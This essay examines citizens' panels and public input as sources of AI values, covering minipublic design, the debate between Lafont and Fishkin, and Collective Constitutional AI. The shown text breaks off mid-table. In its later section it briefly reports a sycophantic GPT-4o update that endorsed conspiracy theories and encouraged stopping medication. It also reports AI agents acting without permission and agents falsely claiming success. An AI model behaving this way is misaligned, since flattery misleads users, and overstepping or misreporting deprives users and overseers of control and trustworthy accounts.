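# Citizens' panels that hear expert witnesses as a source of AI values

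## How a citizens' panel with expert witnesses works, and how it could set an AI's values

Companies that build AI chatbots write documents describing how the chatbots should behave, including which requests to refuse, how to handle a political argument, and what to tell someone who is grieving. They then train their models to follow these documents. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, yet according to Scientific American, this work has few regulations and no agreed method, and until recently the companies took little outside advice.

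People disagree about whose advice to take, and some would turn to specialists. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been talking to scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* reports that, after a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, the company gave Claude a tool that returns a short reminder of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task, and misbehaviour fell markedly on several internal tests. A survey of the public would probably not have produced the idea for this tool.

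Others would ask the people affected by the models. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) starts from the view that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, showed about 1,000 people in 19 countries a series of prompts with four possible answers each, and asked them to rank the answers and explain their choices. But the participants judged each example in isolation, so they could favour allowing erotica, for instance, without having to think about children's safety. OpenAI concluded that it needed methods that give people more context and more time to deliberate.

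A minipublic is a group of lay people, selected to resemble a population, that learns about a question, deliberates and reports a judgement. In most minipublics, specialists or advocates serve as expert witnesses. They present to the participants or answer their questions but have no vote. The witnesses supply facts and arguments, and the lay people decide what matters, though it is hard to establish whether these two jobs stay separate in practice.

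### Dahl's proposal

The political scientist Robert Dahl introduced the idea in 1970 and developed it further in his 1989 book *Democracy and Its Critics*. *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies* (Spada and Peixoto, 2025) quotes the book at length. Dahl imagined a "minipopulus" of perhaps a thousand randomly selected citizens who would deliberate on one issue for perhaps a year and then announce their choices. A separate minipopulus could set the agenda. A committee of scholars and specialists would advise the citizens, who could also hold hearings and commission research.

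Ned Crosby founded the citizens' jury in the United States in 1971, and Peter Dienel created a similar format, the planning cell, in Germany in the same decade. The median citizens' panel in the database kept by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has 40 participants.

### The process step by step

*Forms of Mini-publics* (Escobar and Elstub, 2017) divides the process into planning and recruitment, learning, deliberation, decision and follow-up. A stewarding committee usually oversees it. In consensus conferences and American citizens' juries, an outside committee has a good deal of power before the citizens meet, because it selects the participants, prepares the information packs, picks the facilitators and draws up the list of experts from which the citizens choose. The committee typically includes academics, practitioners, issue experts and interest groups.

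Recruitment starts with a random sample of the population. Organisers usually send 10,000 to 30,000 invitations, according to *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026). They then hold a stratified lottery among those who accept, so that the panel's mix of age, gender, social class and similar traits matches the population's. Politicians and people with a personal or professional interest in the question cannot serve. Organisers normally pay participants.

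A small panel's views can differ substantially from the public's. Spada and Peixoto give the example of a 40-person panel and a policy that 60% of the population supports. The margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so in repeated random draws, support on the panel would range from 45% to 75% before deliberation began. They think stratifying by demographic traits does not solve this, and few of the people invited agree to take part. Escobar and Elstub concede that smaller minipublics are diverse but not statistically representative. A panel of 40 could therefore show an AI developer that a rule has overwhelming public support, but not whether that support is 55% or 45%. The developer would also have to decide which population the panel should resemble, since its users live in many countries.

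The learning phase begins with written or filmed briefing materials, which usually include arguments for and against. Participants then hear and cross-examine witnesses, who can include scientists, officials, politicians, activists and business or community representatives. In the Danish consensus conference, citizens spend preparatory weekends learning about the topic and choosing their experts from a list before questioning them in person. Members of longer processes can often ask for more witnesses or information. In *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter of a 2020 OECD study, Česnulaitytė gives this as one reason why citizens' assemblies spread their meetings over many weeks.

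Participants then discuss what they have heard, mostly in small groups, because not everyone will speak in front of the whole panel. A neutral facilitator moderates. Organisers may also assign seats so that each table mixes people of different attitudes and backgrounds. The aim is for participants to reconsider their first ideas in light of the testimony and one another's experiences, and so reach a considered judgement, which is the opinion a person holds after learning the relevant facts and weighing opposing arguments.

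The process ends in a vote or a survey. Citizens' assemblies mostly decide by majority and often also publish a minority report. According to Kyi and colleagues, organisers often pass on only the recommendations that more than 75% of members support. This threshold seems to exclude few proposals, since in a study they cite by Lage and colleagues, three quarters of proposed policies won more than 90% agreement. Agreement this high could mean that deliberation is good at finding common ground, but one would also expect it from a panel that had heard only one side.

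### Juries, assemblies, consensus conferences and polls

The main types of minipublic differ in size, length and output. The table's ranges come from Escobar and Elstub, and its averages come from Česnulaitytė, who drew on 289 processes commissioned by public authorities.

| Type | Participants | Days of meetings | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' jury | 12–26 (average 34) | 2–5 (average 4.1) | Joint recommendations or verdict |
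| Consensus conference | 10–25 (average 16) | 7–8 (average 4.0) | Joint report, usually by full consensus |
| Citizens' assembly | 100–160 (average 90) | 20–30 (average 18.8) | Detailed recommendations |
| Deliberative poll | 100–500 (average 226) | 2–3 (average 1.6) | Survey results before and after, no joint text |

The average jury is larger than you would expect from the range because the OECD's category includes Canadian and Australian panels, which tend to have 36 to 45 members. For consensus conferences, the longer figure appears to include the preparatory weekends. A panel's name is also an unreliable guide to its design. The OECD study reclassified five British and Canadian "citizens' assemblies" as juries because their design was closer to a jury's.

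For setting an AI's values, the most important difference between these formats is probably what they produce. A jury or an assembly writes sentences, which a developer could in principle copy into its rules. A deliberative poll, the format Meta uses for its Community Forums on AI, has a larger sample and measures how opinions moved, but it produces only percentages on statements the organisers wrote in advance. A participant who thinks all the options miss the point can say so in the discussion, but the final results don't record that objection.

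### What experts do

Testimony is the best-known job of experts in a minipublic, but they can hold several others:

- An adviser on the agenda helps to decide which question the panel receives and how broad it is.
- An author of the briefing decides which facts and arguments everyone starts from. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a citizens' council on AI whose members would first go through a three-month briefing, with materials compiled by experts in government and industry.
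- A witness presents evidence or argues a case, and answers questions.
- A drafter turns the participants' views into the final text. In German planning cells, the convenors merge the preferences of several parallel groups into one report, which a selection of the participants then approves.
- An engineer turns the text into the data that trains a model.

Participants see only the witness as someone giving testimony. They also read the briefing, but as background, and they may never meet its author. The agenda is usually set before they arrive, and the engineer starts work after they leave.

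OpenAI's ranking exercise was a survey and had no witnesses, but it shows how much can happen in those later stages. Researchers and AI models studied where participants' rankings differed from OpenAI's existing rules, then proposed changes to the rules. Internal reviewers adopted some changes, deferred some and set others aside. OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check the final proposals with the participants, so its reading of their views may not match what they meant. A minipublic with carefully balanced witnesses could still have its verdict misread or set aside at this stage.

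### From a verdict to a model

The most direct way for a panel to set a model's values is through a constitution, a written list of principles that a developer uses to train the model's behaviour. Anthropic's constitution for Claude used to be such a list. The version published in January 2026 is longer and explains the reasons behind the values, because Anthropic thinks a model that understands the reasons will cope better with new situations. In rough outline, Claude uses the document to generate practice material: conversations in which the constitution might matter, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. Anthropic can then train future versions of Claude on this material. According to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the document is also the final authority on the company's intentions for the model, and all other guidance should be consistent with it. A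 panel's principle would take effect by becoming part of that text. Anthropic has already trained an experimental model on principles from the public, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI, though without expert witnesses.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's behaviour policy, the Model Spec, as written mainly for people, who can use it to tell whether a behaviour is intended or a bug. The Model Spec contains hard rules that users and developers cannot override, and defaults that they can. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a group from across the company approves the final text. The company argues that intelligence alone does not tell a model which ethical trade-offs to make, which suggests that people will still have something to decide as models improve. A panel's verdict could enter the Model Spec as a new default. It would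 be less likely to change a hard rule, since OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt public input on higher-ranking provisions.

A verdict can also bypass these documents and lead directly to a product change or a law. Meta added an automatic muting tool to its virtual worlds partly because of a Community Forum on harassment. The Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 sent its recommendations on abortion to parliament, and the government then called a referendum on the relevant constitutional amendment. For AI, Frazier suggests that the government require companies that want certain federal contracts to train their models on one of the constitutions selected by his citizens' council.

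Someone has to interpret a panel's words before they can be used to train a model. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that the model should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum". People can interpret this rule in many ways, and would rank the same answers differently depending on their interpretation. A panel that settles on a vague principle therefore leaves much of the decision to whoever writes the examples. Training is also imperfect, and both companies say their models do not always behave as the documents intend.

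### Inform and capture

Informing participants means improving their factual beliefs or giving them more to consider, while leaving them to weigh it by their own values. Capturing a panel means fixing its verdict through the choice of witnesses, facts, frames or options, so that the verdict reflects the values of experts or organisers rather than those of the participants. Framing an issue means presenting it so that some considerations seem central and others are overlooked. Participants may change their minds in either case, so a change of opinion after testimony is not by itself evidence of capture. It would be stronger evidence if a different but equally defensible set of witnesses had led the same people to a different verdict.

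A jury might be asked whether a company may train its models on users' conversations. Kyi and colleagues propose using minipublics for a closely related question. Most jurors might believe that deleting a conversation also removes its influence from the model, until an engineer explains that deletion does not change a model already trained on it. A juror who cares most about privacy may now want the company to ask permission first, while one who cares most about getting better medical answers may still accept the practice. Both have learned the same fact, but they judge the practice differently because their values differ.

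An Irish example comes closer to capture. The political scientist Eoin O'Malley, quoted in *Citizens’ assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016), recalls that when the experts agreed with one another, members of a citizens' jury tended to follow them. All the experts favoured keeping Ireland's electoral system, and as a result, he says, its flaws got less debate than they should have. O'Malley and his colleagues had not set out to produce a particular result, but capture can happen unintentionally when the witnesses happen to agree. His account does not establish, however, that the members would have voted differently after hearing a critic of the system.

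## The case for letting citizens decide after they have heard experts

The Irish jury on electoral reform may have leaned too heavily on its witnesses. Without any witnesses, though, a panel could easily choose a rule because of something false that most members believed when they arrived. The case for letting lay people decide after expert testimony rests on four claims:

1. A good rule for an AI system depends on facts, such as how often a product harms its users, and on values, such as how much harm is too much.
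2. Experts know more of the facts than most people do.
3. Experts have no comparable authority over the values.
4. Lay people can weigh expert testimony if they have enough time and hear witnesses who disagree.

If all four claims are true, citizens should make the decision, but only after hearing from experts. Hardly anyone disputes that experts know more of the facts. People disagree more about whether experts lack authority over values, whether lay people can tell good testimony from bad, and whether facts and values are separate enough for different people to handle them.

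### Citizens choose the aims and experts find the means

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano, in *Deliberative Systems* (2012), defends leaving the values to citizens. He thinks citizens are in charge of society as long as they choose its basic aims, meaning the things people value for their own sake, the trade-offs between those things, and any limits on what the state may do to pursue them. Politicians, officials and experts then work out how to achieve the aims and what the consequences will be.

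Christiano argues that people learn their own values and interests through everyday life, so expertise matters less for choosing aims than for designing policy. People also have more at stake in the choice of aims. Economic theories can reflect their developers' interests, but he thinks this is much less common than it is with aims, so citizens need an equal vote on the aims but not on the theories. Finally, whoever controls the aims largely controls the society if everyone else pursues those aims faithfully, which Christiano calls "a very big if".

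He writes about whole democracies and mentions minipublics only in a footnote, as a small version of the same division of labour. If an AI developer divided the work this way, citizens would decide how to weigh users' privacy against their safety, or whether a chatbot may ever pretend to be human. Researchers would estimate how often each policy leads to harm, and engineers would find out which policies a model can follow reliably.

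Some people have probably thought much more carefully about values than others, and a good ethicist may be able to show a juror that two of her principles conflict. But the ethicist's training doesn't settle which principle the juror should give up, and another ethicist might well give her different advice.

### Whether lay people can weigh testimony

James Fishkin, the Stanford political scientist who developed the deliberative poll, reports in Persuasion's *Deliberation can save democracy* that his research programme on it has covered 160 cases since 1994. In a book passage The Gazette quotes, he stresses that participants judge the merits of competing arguments rather than just acquiring information.

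Most people have little reason to study the issues at home. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that one vote is so unlikely to decide an election that becoming informed isn't worth a voter's time. A juror on a panel of 20 has far more influence over the result, and she doesn't have to find the expert witnesses herself.

A citizen on a panel doesn't need to become an expert. Surveys find that between 30% and 60% of people get basic questions about politics wrong. In *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, Christiano (2019) disagrees with some writers who take this as proof that citizens cannot make good decisions. He argues that people do just as badly on questions about what is in their food or how their machines work, but still get what they want from both by relying on mechanics, doctors and friends who know more. In his view, good decisions depend on whether society is organised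 so that these shortcuts are usually good ones.

It is harder to see how a juror should choose between two experts who disagree, and Christiano is pessimistic about this. His 2012 chapter describes how knowledge passes from an economist to a policy analyst, then to a politician or journalist, and finally to the public. Each step loses some content, often the part a listener would need to judge which of two theories is better. He concludes that unless almost all experts agree, a layperson isn't justified in picking one side over the other.

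His solution is to have experts rule out the theories that hardly any of them accept. Decision-makers may then legitimately act on any of the others, even if they can't explain why they prefer it. He accepts that this makes the choice somewhat arbitrary. For a minipublic, his solution suggests a weaker version of the claim that lay people can weigh testimony. Jurors may not be able to work out which expert is right, but they can find out which positions experts take seriously and what would follow from each.

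Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, has argued that including people with diverse perspectives leads to better collective judgements, which is another reason to use a cross-section of the public. A panel on chatbots that includes a carer, a teenager and a night-shift worker might ask about uses that no psychologist has thought to study. On Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws* (Landemore, 2026), she discusses why people should not leave decisions about AI's purpose and limits solely to officials, technical experts and companies, and proposes global public deliberation.

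If Landemore is right, lay people can improve a panel's grasp of the facts as well as supply its values. But the philosopher Cristina Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, points out that an argument from better results doesn't favour citizens in particular, because it would also justify adding foreigners or specialists if they made the panel more diverse. This implication is awkward for a national law, but including foreigners seems right anyway for a chatbot with users in many countries.

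### A chatbot whose risk is in dispute

Suppose a panel must decide whether a company may offer a companion chatbot, which acts as a friend or partner to its users. The chatbot gives each user 1 unit of benefit (the numbers are invented). Some users become dependent on it, and one panel member thinks dependence does each of them 20 units of harm. If the risk of dependence is *p*, the expected net benefit per user is 1 − 20*p*, so she will allow the chatbot only if *p* is below 1/20, or 5%.

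One witness tells the panel that the risk of dependence is 2%. Among 1,000 users, that means 20 cases and 400 units of harm, against 1,000 units of benefit, so a panelist would allow the chatbot. Another witness puts the risk at 10%, which means 100 cases and 2,000 units of harm, so the same panelist would prohibit it. She applies the same values in both cases but reaches opposite rules because the estimates differ.

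Other members may weigh dependence differently:

| Cost of one case of dependence | Highest acceptable risk | Rule if the risk is 2% | Rule if the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 20% | Allow | Allow |
| 20 units | 5% | Allow | Prohibit |
| 100 units | 1% | Prohibit | Prohibit |

The dispute between the witnesses matters only to members who put the cost between 10 and 50 units. If most of the panel falls in that range, whoever chooses the witnesses has a lot of power over the verdict. If hardly anyone does, inviting either witness would lead to much the same result.

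The member who puts the cost at 20 may not be able to tell which witness is right. If she thinks they are equally likely to be right, she estimates the risk at 6% and should prohibit the chatbot. She should allow it only if she is more than 62.5% confident in the lower figure. She can therefore choose a rule without settling the scientific dispute, but she still needs some idea of how credible each witness is.

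Testimony can therefore properly change a panel's rule without changing anyone's values. Surveys of people who have heard no testimony also call for caution, because their answers mix their values with their guesses about the facts. For example, someone who would accept a risk of up to 5% and guesses that the actual risk is 1% will tell a pollster that companion chatbots are fine.

Beliefs about benefits matter in the same way. Meta held a Community Forum in October 2024 with about 900 people in five countries. After deliberating, fewer participants agreed that people will feel less lonely with AI, according to CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the Stanford research centre that worked on the forum. If the member in the example came to think the chatbot was only half as useful as she had supposed, the highest risk she would accept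 would fall from 5% to 2.5%.

The calculation leaves out some values. It adds up harms and benefits across everyone, so it doesn't account for many people gaining a little while a few lose a great deal. It also leaves out the objection of a member who thinks it is wrong for a company to sell friendship to lonely people at all. Christiano would count her view as a limit on how society may pursue its aims, and no estimate of the risk will change it.

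### Where facts and values mix

In the example, the witnesses supply *p* and the citizens supply everything else. Real testimony rarely separates facts from values this neatly, because an expert has to make some value choices before she can produce a number.

The panel member must first decide what counts as harm. Perhaps the witness who said 2% counted only users who had stopped seeing other people, while the one who said 10% also counted users who felt upset when the service went down. Both could be right. Suppose 2% of users suffer severe harm of 20 units each, and another 8% suffer mild harm of 2 units each. The expected harm per user is then 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.56 units, less than the benefit of 1 unit. The member should allow the chatbot, though she would have prohibited it if she had heard "10%" and assumed every case was severe.

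Someone also has to choose which risks to study. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that science aims at significant truths, and people's values affect what they consider significant. A panel might hear a great deal about hours of use, which a company can easily record, and nothing about users' marriages, because nobody has studied them. Christiano worries that if one group in society pays for the research, the results may come to reflect that group's interests, especially in the social sciences, where more depends on guesswork. He adds that a minipublic relies on the wider society's division of intellectual labour, so it would have the same problem however fairly its organisers chose among the available experts.

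The burden of proof is also partly a value choice. Kitcher notes that the surest way to avoid accepting anything false is to accept nothing, so anyone who wants to learn something must risk some errors. Which errors to risk depends on how bad they are. If the panel allows the chatbot and the true risk is 10%, each user loses 1 unit on average. If it prohibits the chatbot and the true risk is 2%, each potential user misses out on 0.6 units. This is why the member needed 62.5% confidence earlier, and she would need more if she cared more about dependence. A witness who says there is "no evidence" that a chatbot is dangerous has already chosen how strong the evidence must be, and he may have used his discipline's usual standard rather than the member's.

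One reply is to invite opposed witnesses. Christiano thinks competition between experts with different political aims helps to expose mistakes, because experts care about their reputations and others who understand the subject are watching. A Finnish minipublic on COVID-19 restrictions offers some reassurance, since neither the experts' fields nor the order in which they spoke had a systematic effect on participants' views. But opposed witnesses can still make the same questionable assumptions. A debate between psychologists over whether a figure is 2% or 10% won't help much if both left out the same kind of harm. Organisers should probably look for witnesses who differ in how they define and measure the problem, as well as in their conclusions.

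Another reply is to have witnesses disclose their value assumptions. A witness on companion chatbots could tell the panel how she defined dependence, which users the studies left out, and how sure she needed to be before reporting an effect. Members could then ask how a different definition would change the estimate. This works only for assumptions the witness notices, and people in the same field may all overlook the same ones. Lay members can sometimes help. Christiano thinks people with long experience of a problem can point out anomalies in a theory and suggest new questions for researchers.

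Although these replies don't fully separate facts from values, the case for letting citizens decide requires only that the panel can find the important value choices in the testimony and change them. I expect a panel could do this with a definition of dependence but would struggle when the choice is hidden in a statistical method.

Testimony that changes the weights themselves is a harder case. Suppose a former user describes his years with a companion chatbot, and a panel member then raises the weight she gives to the harm of dependence from 20 units to 50. She may have understood for the first time what dependence is like, or a moving story may have swayed her. Christiano (2019) raises this problem for democracy in general. We hope that debate will improve people's preferences, but we can call a change an improvement only if we assume something about what is really in the person's interest,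 and democracy is supposed to stay neutral about that within broad limits.

### Why people outside the panel might trust it

Only a panel's members learn from it, so everyone else needs some reason to accept the result. Warren and Gastil (2015), in *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?*, argue that minipublics can serve as "trusted information proxies", and sometimes as proxies for the decision itself when members largely agree.

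On their account, trusting someone means judging that she is competent and that her interests match yours. Few people in politics meet both conditions. Legislators and lobbyists know a lot, but tend to use their knowledge to defend conclusions they have already reached. People with no strong commitments mostly know little about the issue. Random selection should produce a panel with few committed partisans, and the learning phase should then make it competent.

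Warren and Gastil's first case is the citizens' assembly on electoral reform in British Columbia, Canada. After ten months of work, more than 90% of its members backed a complicated system, the single transferable vote. Most voters knew little about this system when they voted on it in May 2005, but 57.7% supported it, just short of the 60% it needed. According to surveys Warren and Gastil cited, about three fifths of voters mainly wanted to know whether the assembly consisted of people like them. A more educated group also asked whether it was competent. In both groups, people who knew more about the assembly were more likely to vote yes. When the province held another referendum in 2009, after most people had forgotten the assembly, support was only 39%.

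Warren and Gastil take this as evidence that trust in the assembly won votes for reform in 2005. They may be right, but other things could have changed in four years, and people who followed the assembly may have already been more in favor of reform.

The evidence from Oregon is better because researchers ran an experiment there. Under the state's Citizens' Initiative Review, a panel of 24 voters spent five days studying a ballot measure, hearing from both sides and questioning neutral witnesses. It then wrote a one-page statement, which the state sent to every household with a registered voter. In 2010 one panel considered a measure on mandatory minimum sentences. Close to 70% of the public supported the measure. Most panellists said they had arrived undecided, and the panel ended up 21 to 3 against it. In an online survey experiment, about two thirds of voters who had not seen the statement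 supported the measure, compared with 40% of those who had read it.

Reading the statement didn't make voters more certain of their position, and it made them more likely to think they needed more information, so they don't seem to have followed it blindly. *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) reports a later set of thirteen experiments on these reviews. The panels' work improved voters' knowledge fairly evenly across groups, though gains were slightly smaller for racial and ethnic minorities and some income brackets.

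Evaluators rated the 2010 Oregon panels highly and found only one weakness, that the panels did not examine the value questions behind each measure fully enough. That is a problem for anyone who wants experts to handle the facts and citizens to handle the values. A panel with only a few days may spend most of them on questions that witnesses can answer.

Trust also requires people to know that the panel exists. Bächtiger and Goldberg, in *Towards a More Robust, but Limited and Contingent Defence*, report that people outside a minipublic often know only that it took place and perhaps which way it leaned. Oregon mails its panels' statements to voters shortly before they vote. An AI developer would need an equivalent, since most users have no reason to read about how a company chose its rules.

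### Lafont's objection

Lafont thinks the usual defence of minipublics combines two claims that undermine each other. The first is that the panel mirrors the population, and the second is that learning and discussion turn raw opinions into considered ones. The panel resembles the public before it hears any witnesses, including in how little it knows. Afterwards its opinions may be better, but they are no longer the public's, because the members have become more like experts.

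Lafont then asks whether the quality of a panel's opinions or its resemblance to the public is supposed to justify giving it power. If it is quality, actual experts might do even better, and it becomes unclear why uninformed people should vote in elections. If it is resemblance, the learning phase has weakened the justification by making the panel less like the public. She thinks a panel would usurp the people's voice if it claimed to speak for them after its views had changed.

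A defender might say that the panel shows what everyone else would think if they had heard the same testimony. Lafont replies that an individual can't assume she would have agreed with the majority. The minority heard the same witnesses and reached the opposite conclusion, and she might have joined them. Since a representative panel contains people with conflicting values, the majority can't share everyone's values.

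In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, a later reply to critics, Lafont (2020) says deference is blind when you have no reason to expect the decision to match your own interests, values and aims. She doesn't object to knowing nothing about an issue and following someone who probably shares your values, as people do when they vote for a party.

Fishkin answers that a government has to follow some majority, and the informed one is better. Nobody would want a jury to give its verdict before the trial. In a 2011 deliberative poll on Japan's pensions, support for switching to private accounts fell from 69% to 29% after participants had considered the risk of investing for their own retirement. People outside the poll could judge that reason for themselves, so they didn't have to follow the result blindly. This seems right, but it helps only people who hear the reasons. Lafont adds that people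 who check the reasons are then trusting their own judgement rather than the panel's.

Bächtiger and Goldberg suggest that people follow a panel's recommendation when it agrees with what they already think, and look more closely at the arguments when they are undecided, when the panel disagrees with them, or when the panel was split, with only 52% in favour, for example. Lafont finds this sensible and says it involves no blind deference, but she objects to people with no opinion simply voting with the panel. A proposal that would have won 65% of the vote might then get 80%, which would make its public support look much stronger than it is and hurt those campaigning against it. Her objection applies directly to using panels as proxies for a decision, and less to the Oregon model, where the panel gives voters the arguments on both sides.

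Others would bring more people into the deliberation. According to *Democracy without Shortcuts*, a summary of the debate over Lafont's book of that name, Warren proposes many minipublics, so that people can follow the ones they care about and trust the rest. Fishkin proposes a national holiday called Deliberation Day, on which many panels would discuss the same issue. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) examines experimentally whether automated deliberation could spread some of the benefits to the wider society. If nearly everyone took part, Lafont's objection would mostly disappear, but no country has tried this.

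Lafont herself accepts minipublics that inform public debate without making binding decisions. If a representative sample comes to share a minority's view after hearing the evidence, the minority can cite that result to challenge the majority and reopen the question.

Her objection applies somewhat differently to AI companies, because she is comparing minipublics with decisions by a whole citizenry, while a company's own staff usually write the rules for its chatbot. Users already have to accept rules they had no part in making, so they lose nothing if a panel advises the staff. Her objection has more force if the company announces that the public has chosen its rules, because the panel's members are a tiny share of the users and, after several days with witnesses, no longer think like the rest.

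A panel could reduce the problem by separately publishing the risk estimate it accepted, the weights its members gave to benefits and harms, and the minority's view. Users could then rely on the panel for the facts, which Lafont allows, and apply their own values. Someone who puts the harm of dependence at 5 units might accept the panel's estimate of 10% and see that, by her own values, the company should have allowed the chatbot.

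## The case for asking the public without expert testimony, and Collective Constitutional AI

A company could avoid Lafont's objection by leaving out the witnesses. People who have heard no testimony still think like the population they came from, so the company can report their answers as the public's without guessing what everyone else would have concluded.

Supporters of this approach also think it gives better answers, because they regard people as the authority on how AI should treat them. A user doesn't need an expert to tell her whether she wants a chatbot to flatter her, or to ask before it spends her money. If she hears from an expert first, her answer may reflect the expert's judgement instead of her own.

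The journalist Walter Lippmann and the philosopher John Dewey had this disagreement in the 1920s. Lippmann doubted that ordinary citizens could understand modern government well enough to direct it. Dewey answered that the person wearing a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. *Experimental Publics* applies their debate to generative AI. Only a few companies can afford to build the largest models, but many developers now treat public feedback as necessary for making the technology work.

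### What users know about AI

In the third week of April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained on social media that the chatbot had become sycophantic. It endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not spotted the problem in advance, and by April 29 it had withdrawn the update.

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, argue that users can find such problems because they use a model in more ways than its developer can anticipate. They propose a permanent system for anyone affected by a particular AI to report what happened to them. An administrator would combine the reports over time, and certain patterns would trigger action, such as a return to the previous model.

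Combining the reports matters because one bad experience proves little. After the first COVID-19 vaccinations, doctors noticed cases of heart inflammation, but only an analysis of the US vaccine reporting system showed that the risk was concentrated among younger men. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, in contrast, forwards each complaint to the bank concerned. The banks reply, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from the complaints as a whole.

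Jessica Dai, a computer scientist at Berkeley, develops the argument further in *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026). She writes that the public has important things to say about its experiences with AI, and that decision-makers rarely listen but do respond to evaluations and other aggregated information. She concludes that evaluations built from public feedback could help close the gap between the people who control AI and everyone else.

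Her argument gives a reason to worry about the witnesses at citizens' panels, though it isn't directed at such panels. These witnesses would mostly come from what she calls the "AI elites". At a workshop she ran in August 2026, one speaker showed polls in which AI experts and Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. If a panel became more positive after hearing from AI experts, it might have learned something or adopted the outlook of people who have benefited from AI. Dai also describes a tendency in San Francisco to dismiss opposition to data centres as misinformation. An organiser who thinks this way could use testimony to "correct" people who know the facts and still object.

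Dai and colleagues also argue from consent. A government needs its citizens' continuing consent, and citizens must be able to withdraw it once they see what the government does. Most projects on "democratic AI" ask people for rules before the developer releases a model, when nobody, including the experts, can be sure how the model will behave. People who helped write the rules would still need a way to object to the results.

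Reports from users also change as the technology does. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), which Dai co-wrote, found that the share of Reddit posts raising privacy concerns rose from 0.8% to 2.6%, while the share raising ethical, legal or copyright concerns fell from 2.3% to 0.7%. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) covers 18 months of Reddit posts about harms from AI. Many of the posts about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, describe agents that did something consequential without permission before the user could stop them. Others describe agents that failed at a task but confidently reported success. A panel briefing written a year earlier could easily have missed both problems.

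Dai acknowledges that people who post about ChatGPT on Reddit are a very particular group, and that chat logs don't show why someone used a chatbot or what happened to them afterwards. Researchers can ask about both in a paid study, but they typically pay up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states, and it is unclear how this affects who takes part. She trusts polls only for rough impressions.

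A formal reporting system would have problems too. Dai and colleagues expect some people to file misleading reports to manipulate it, and others not to report at all because they don't know about it or find it too much work. A company running the system could ignore what it learns, and an outside group running it might run out of money.

Informal complaints also tend to be about problems that make good social media posts. Sycophancy was easy to demonstrate and often funny. Around the same time, Reddit users described severe mental health crises involving "spiritual delusions" that ChatGPT appeared to have caused, but OpenAI took no comparably decisive public action. People with such delusions are unlikely to report the chatbot as faulty, which is a good reason to accept reports from friends and family, as Dai and colleagues suggest.

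All this strongly supports asking people what has happened to them, but it gives less support for keeping experts out. Dewey wrote that the person wearing a shoe knows best where it pinches, but he still thought the shoemaker was the best judge of how to fix it. Similarly, OpenAI learned from users' complaints that its chatbot flattered people too much, but not how it should answer someone who has written a bad novel and wants encouragement.

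### How Collective Constitutional AI gathered its rules

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public input into AI, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on the result. CIP's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* presents the work as one of its alignment assemblies, a series it had started earlier that year to gather public judgements on how AI should behave.

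*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account. The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. The researchers couldn't match for race because they depended on the company's demographic data.

The researchers also screened people for familiarity with AI. Participants had to say they had discussed generative AI or ChatGPT with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this screen, they received confused and off-topic statements, including one about going on vacation, even though they had tried to educate participants.

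Huang and colleagues did not expect the screen to bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the screen required considerably more than having heard of ChatGPT, and even that requirement alone would have excluded about two fifths of adults that spring. The process had no learning phase, so the researchers in effect selected people who had already learned something about AI. Those people may well have been more enthusiastic about AI than the average American, or more worried.

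Participants saw a web page headed "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" According to its instructions, AI researchers were running the process, wanted their AI to follow the public's values, and would use the results to train a chatbot. The page also had an FAQ and a feedback form. Participants then voted on short statements and could add their own.

Collective Constitutional AI had no expert witnesses, and its participants did not discuss the statements with one another. Without learning or discussion, it was not a minipublic, although people often group it with citizens' assemblies that hear from experts and Anthropic describes the process as "online deliberation". Huang and colleagues suggest that future versions add deliberation, examples of model behaviour, and more education for communities that know little about AI.

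### How Polis finds agreement

The researchers used Polis, open-source software that governments and other organisations use to map a large group's opinions. Each participant sees one statement at a time and chooses "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure". The researchers modified Polis so that people had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense.

Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The published average of 34 appears to be votes per statement.) The researchers kept 275 statements after moderation, so the average participant voted on at most a seventh of them.

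Polis groups people who vote alike. It first uses principal components analysis, which compresses many variables into a few, to place each participant on a two-dimensional map according to their votes. It then clusters participants who are close together on the map, which here produced two opinion groups.

The researchers ranked the statements by "group-aware consensus". To calculate this score, Polis estimates the probability that a random member of each group would agree with a statement, then multiplies the probabilities together:

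consensus score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the constitution. The table uses invented figures to show how this would work if group A contained three quarters of the participants.

| Agree in group A | Agree in group B | Agree overall | Score | Included? |
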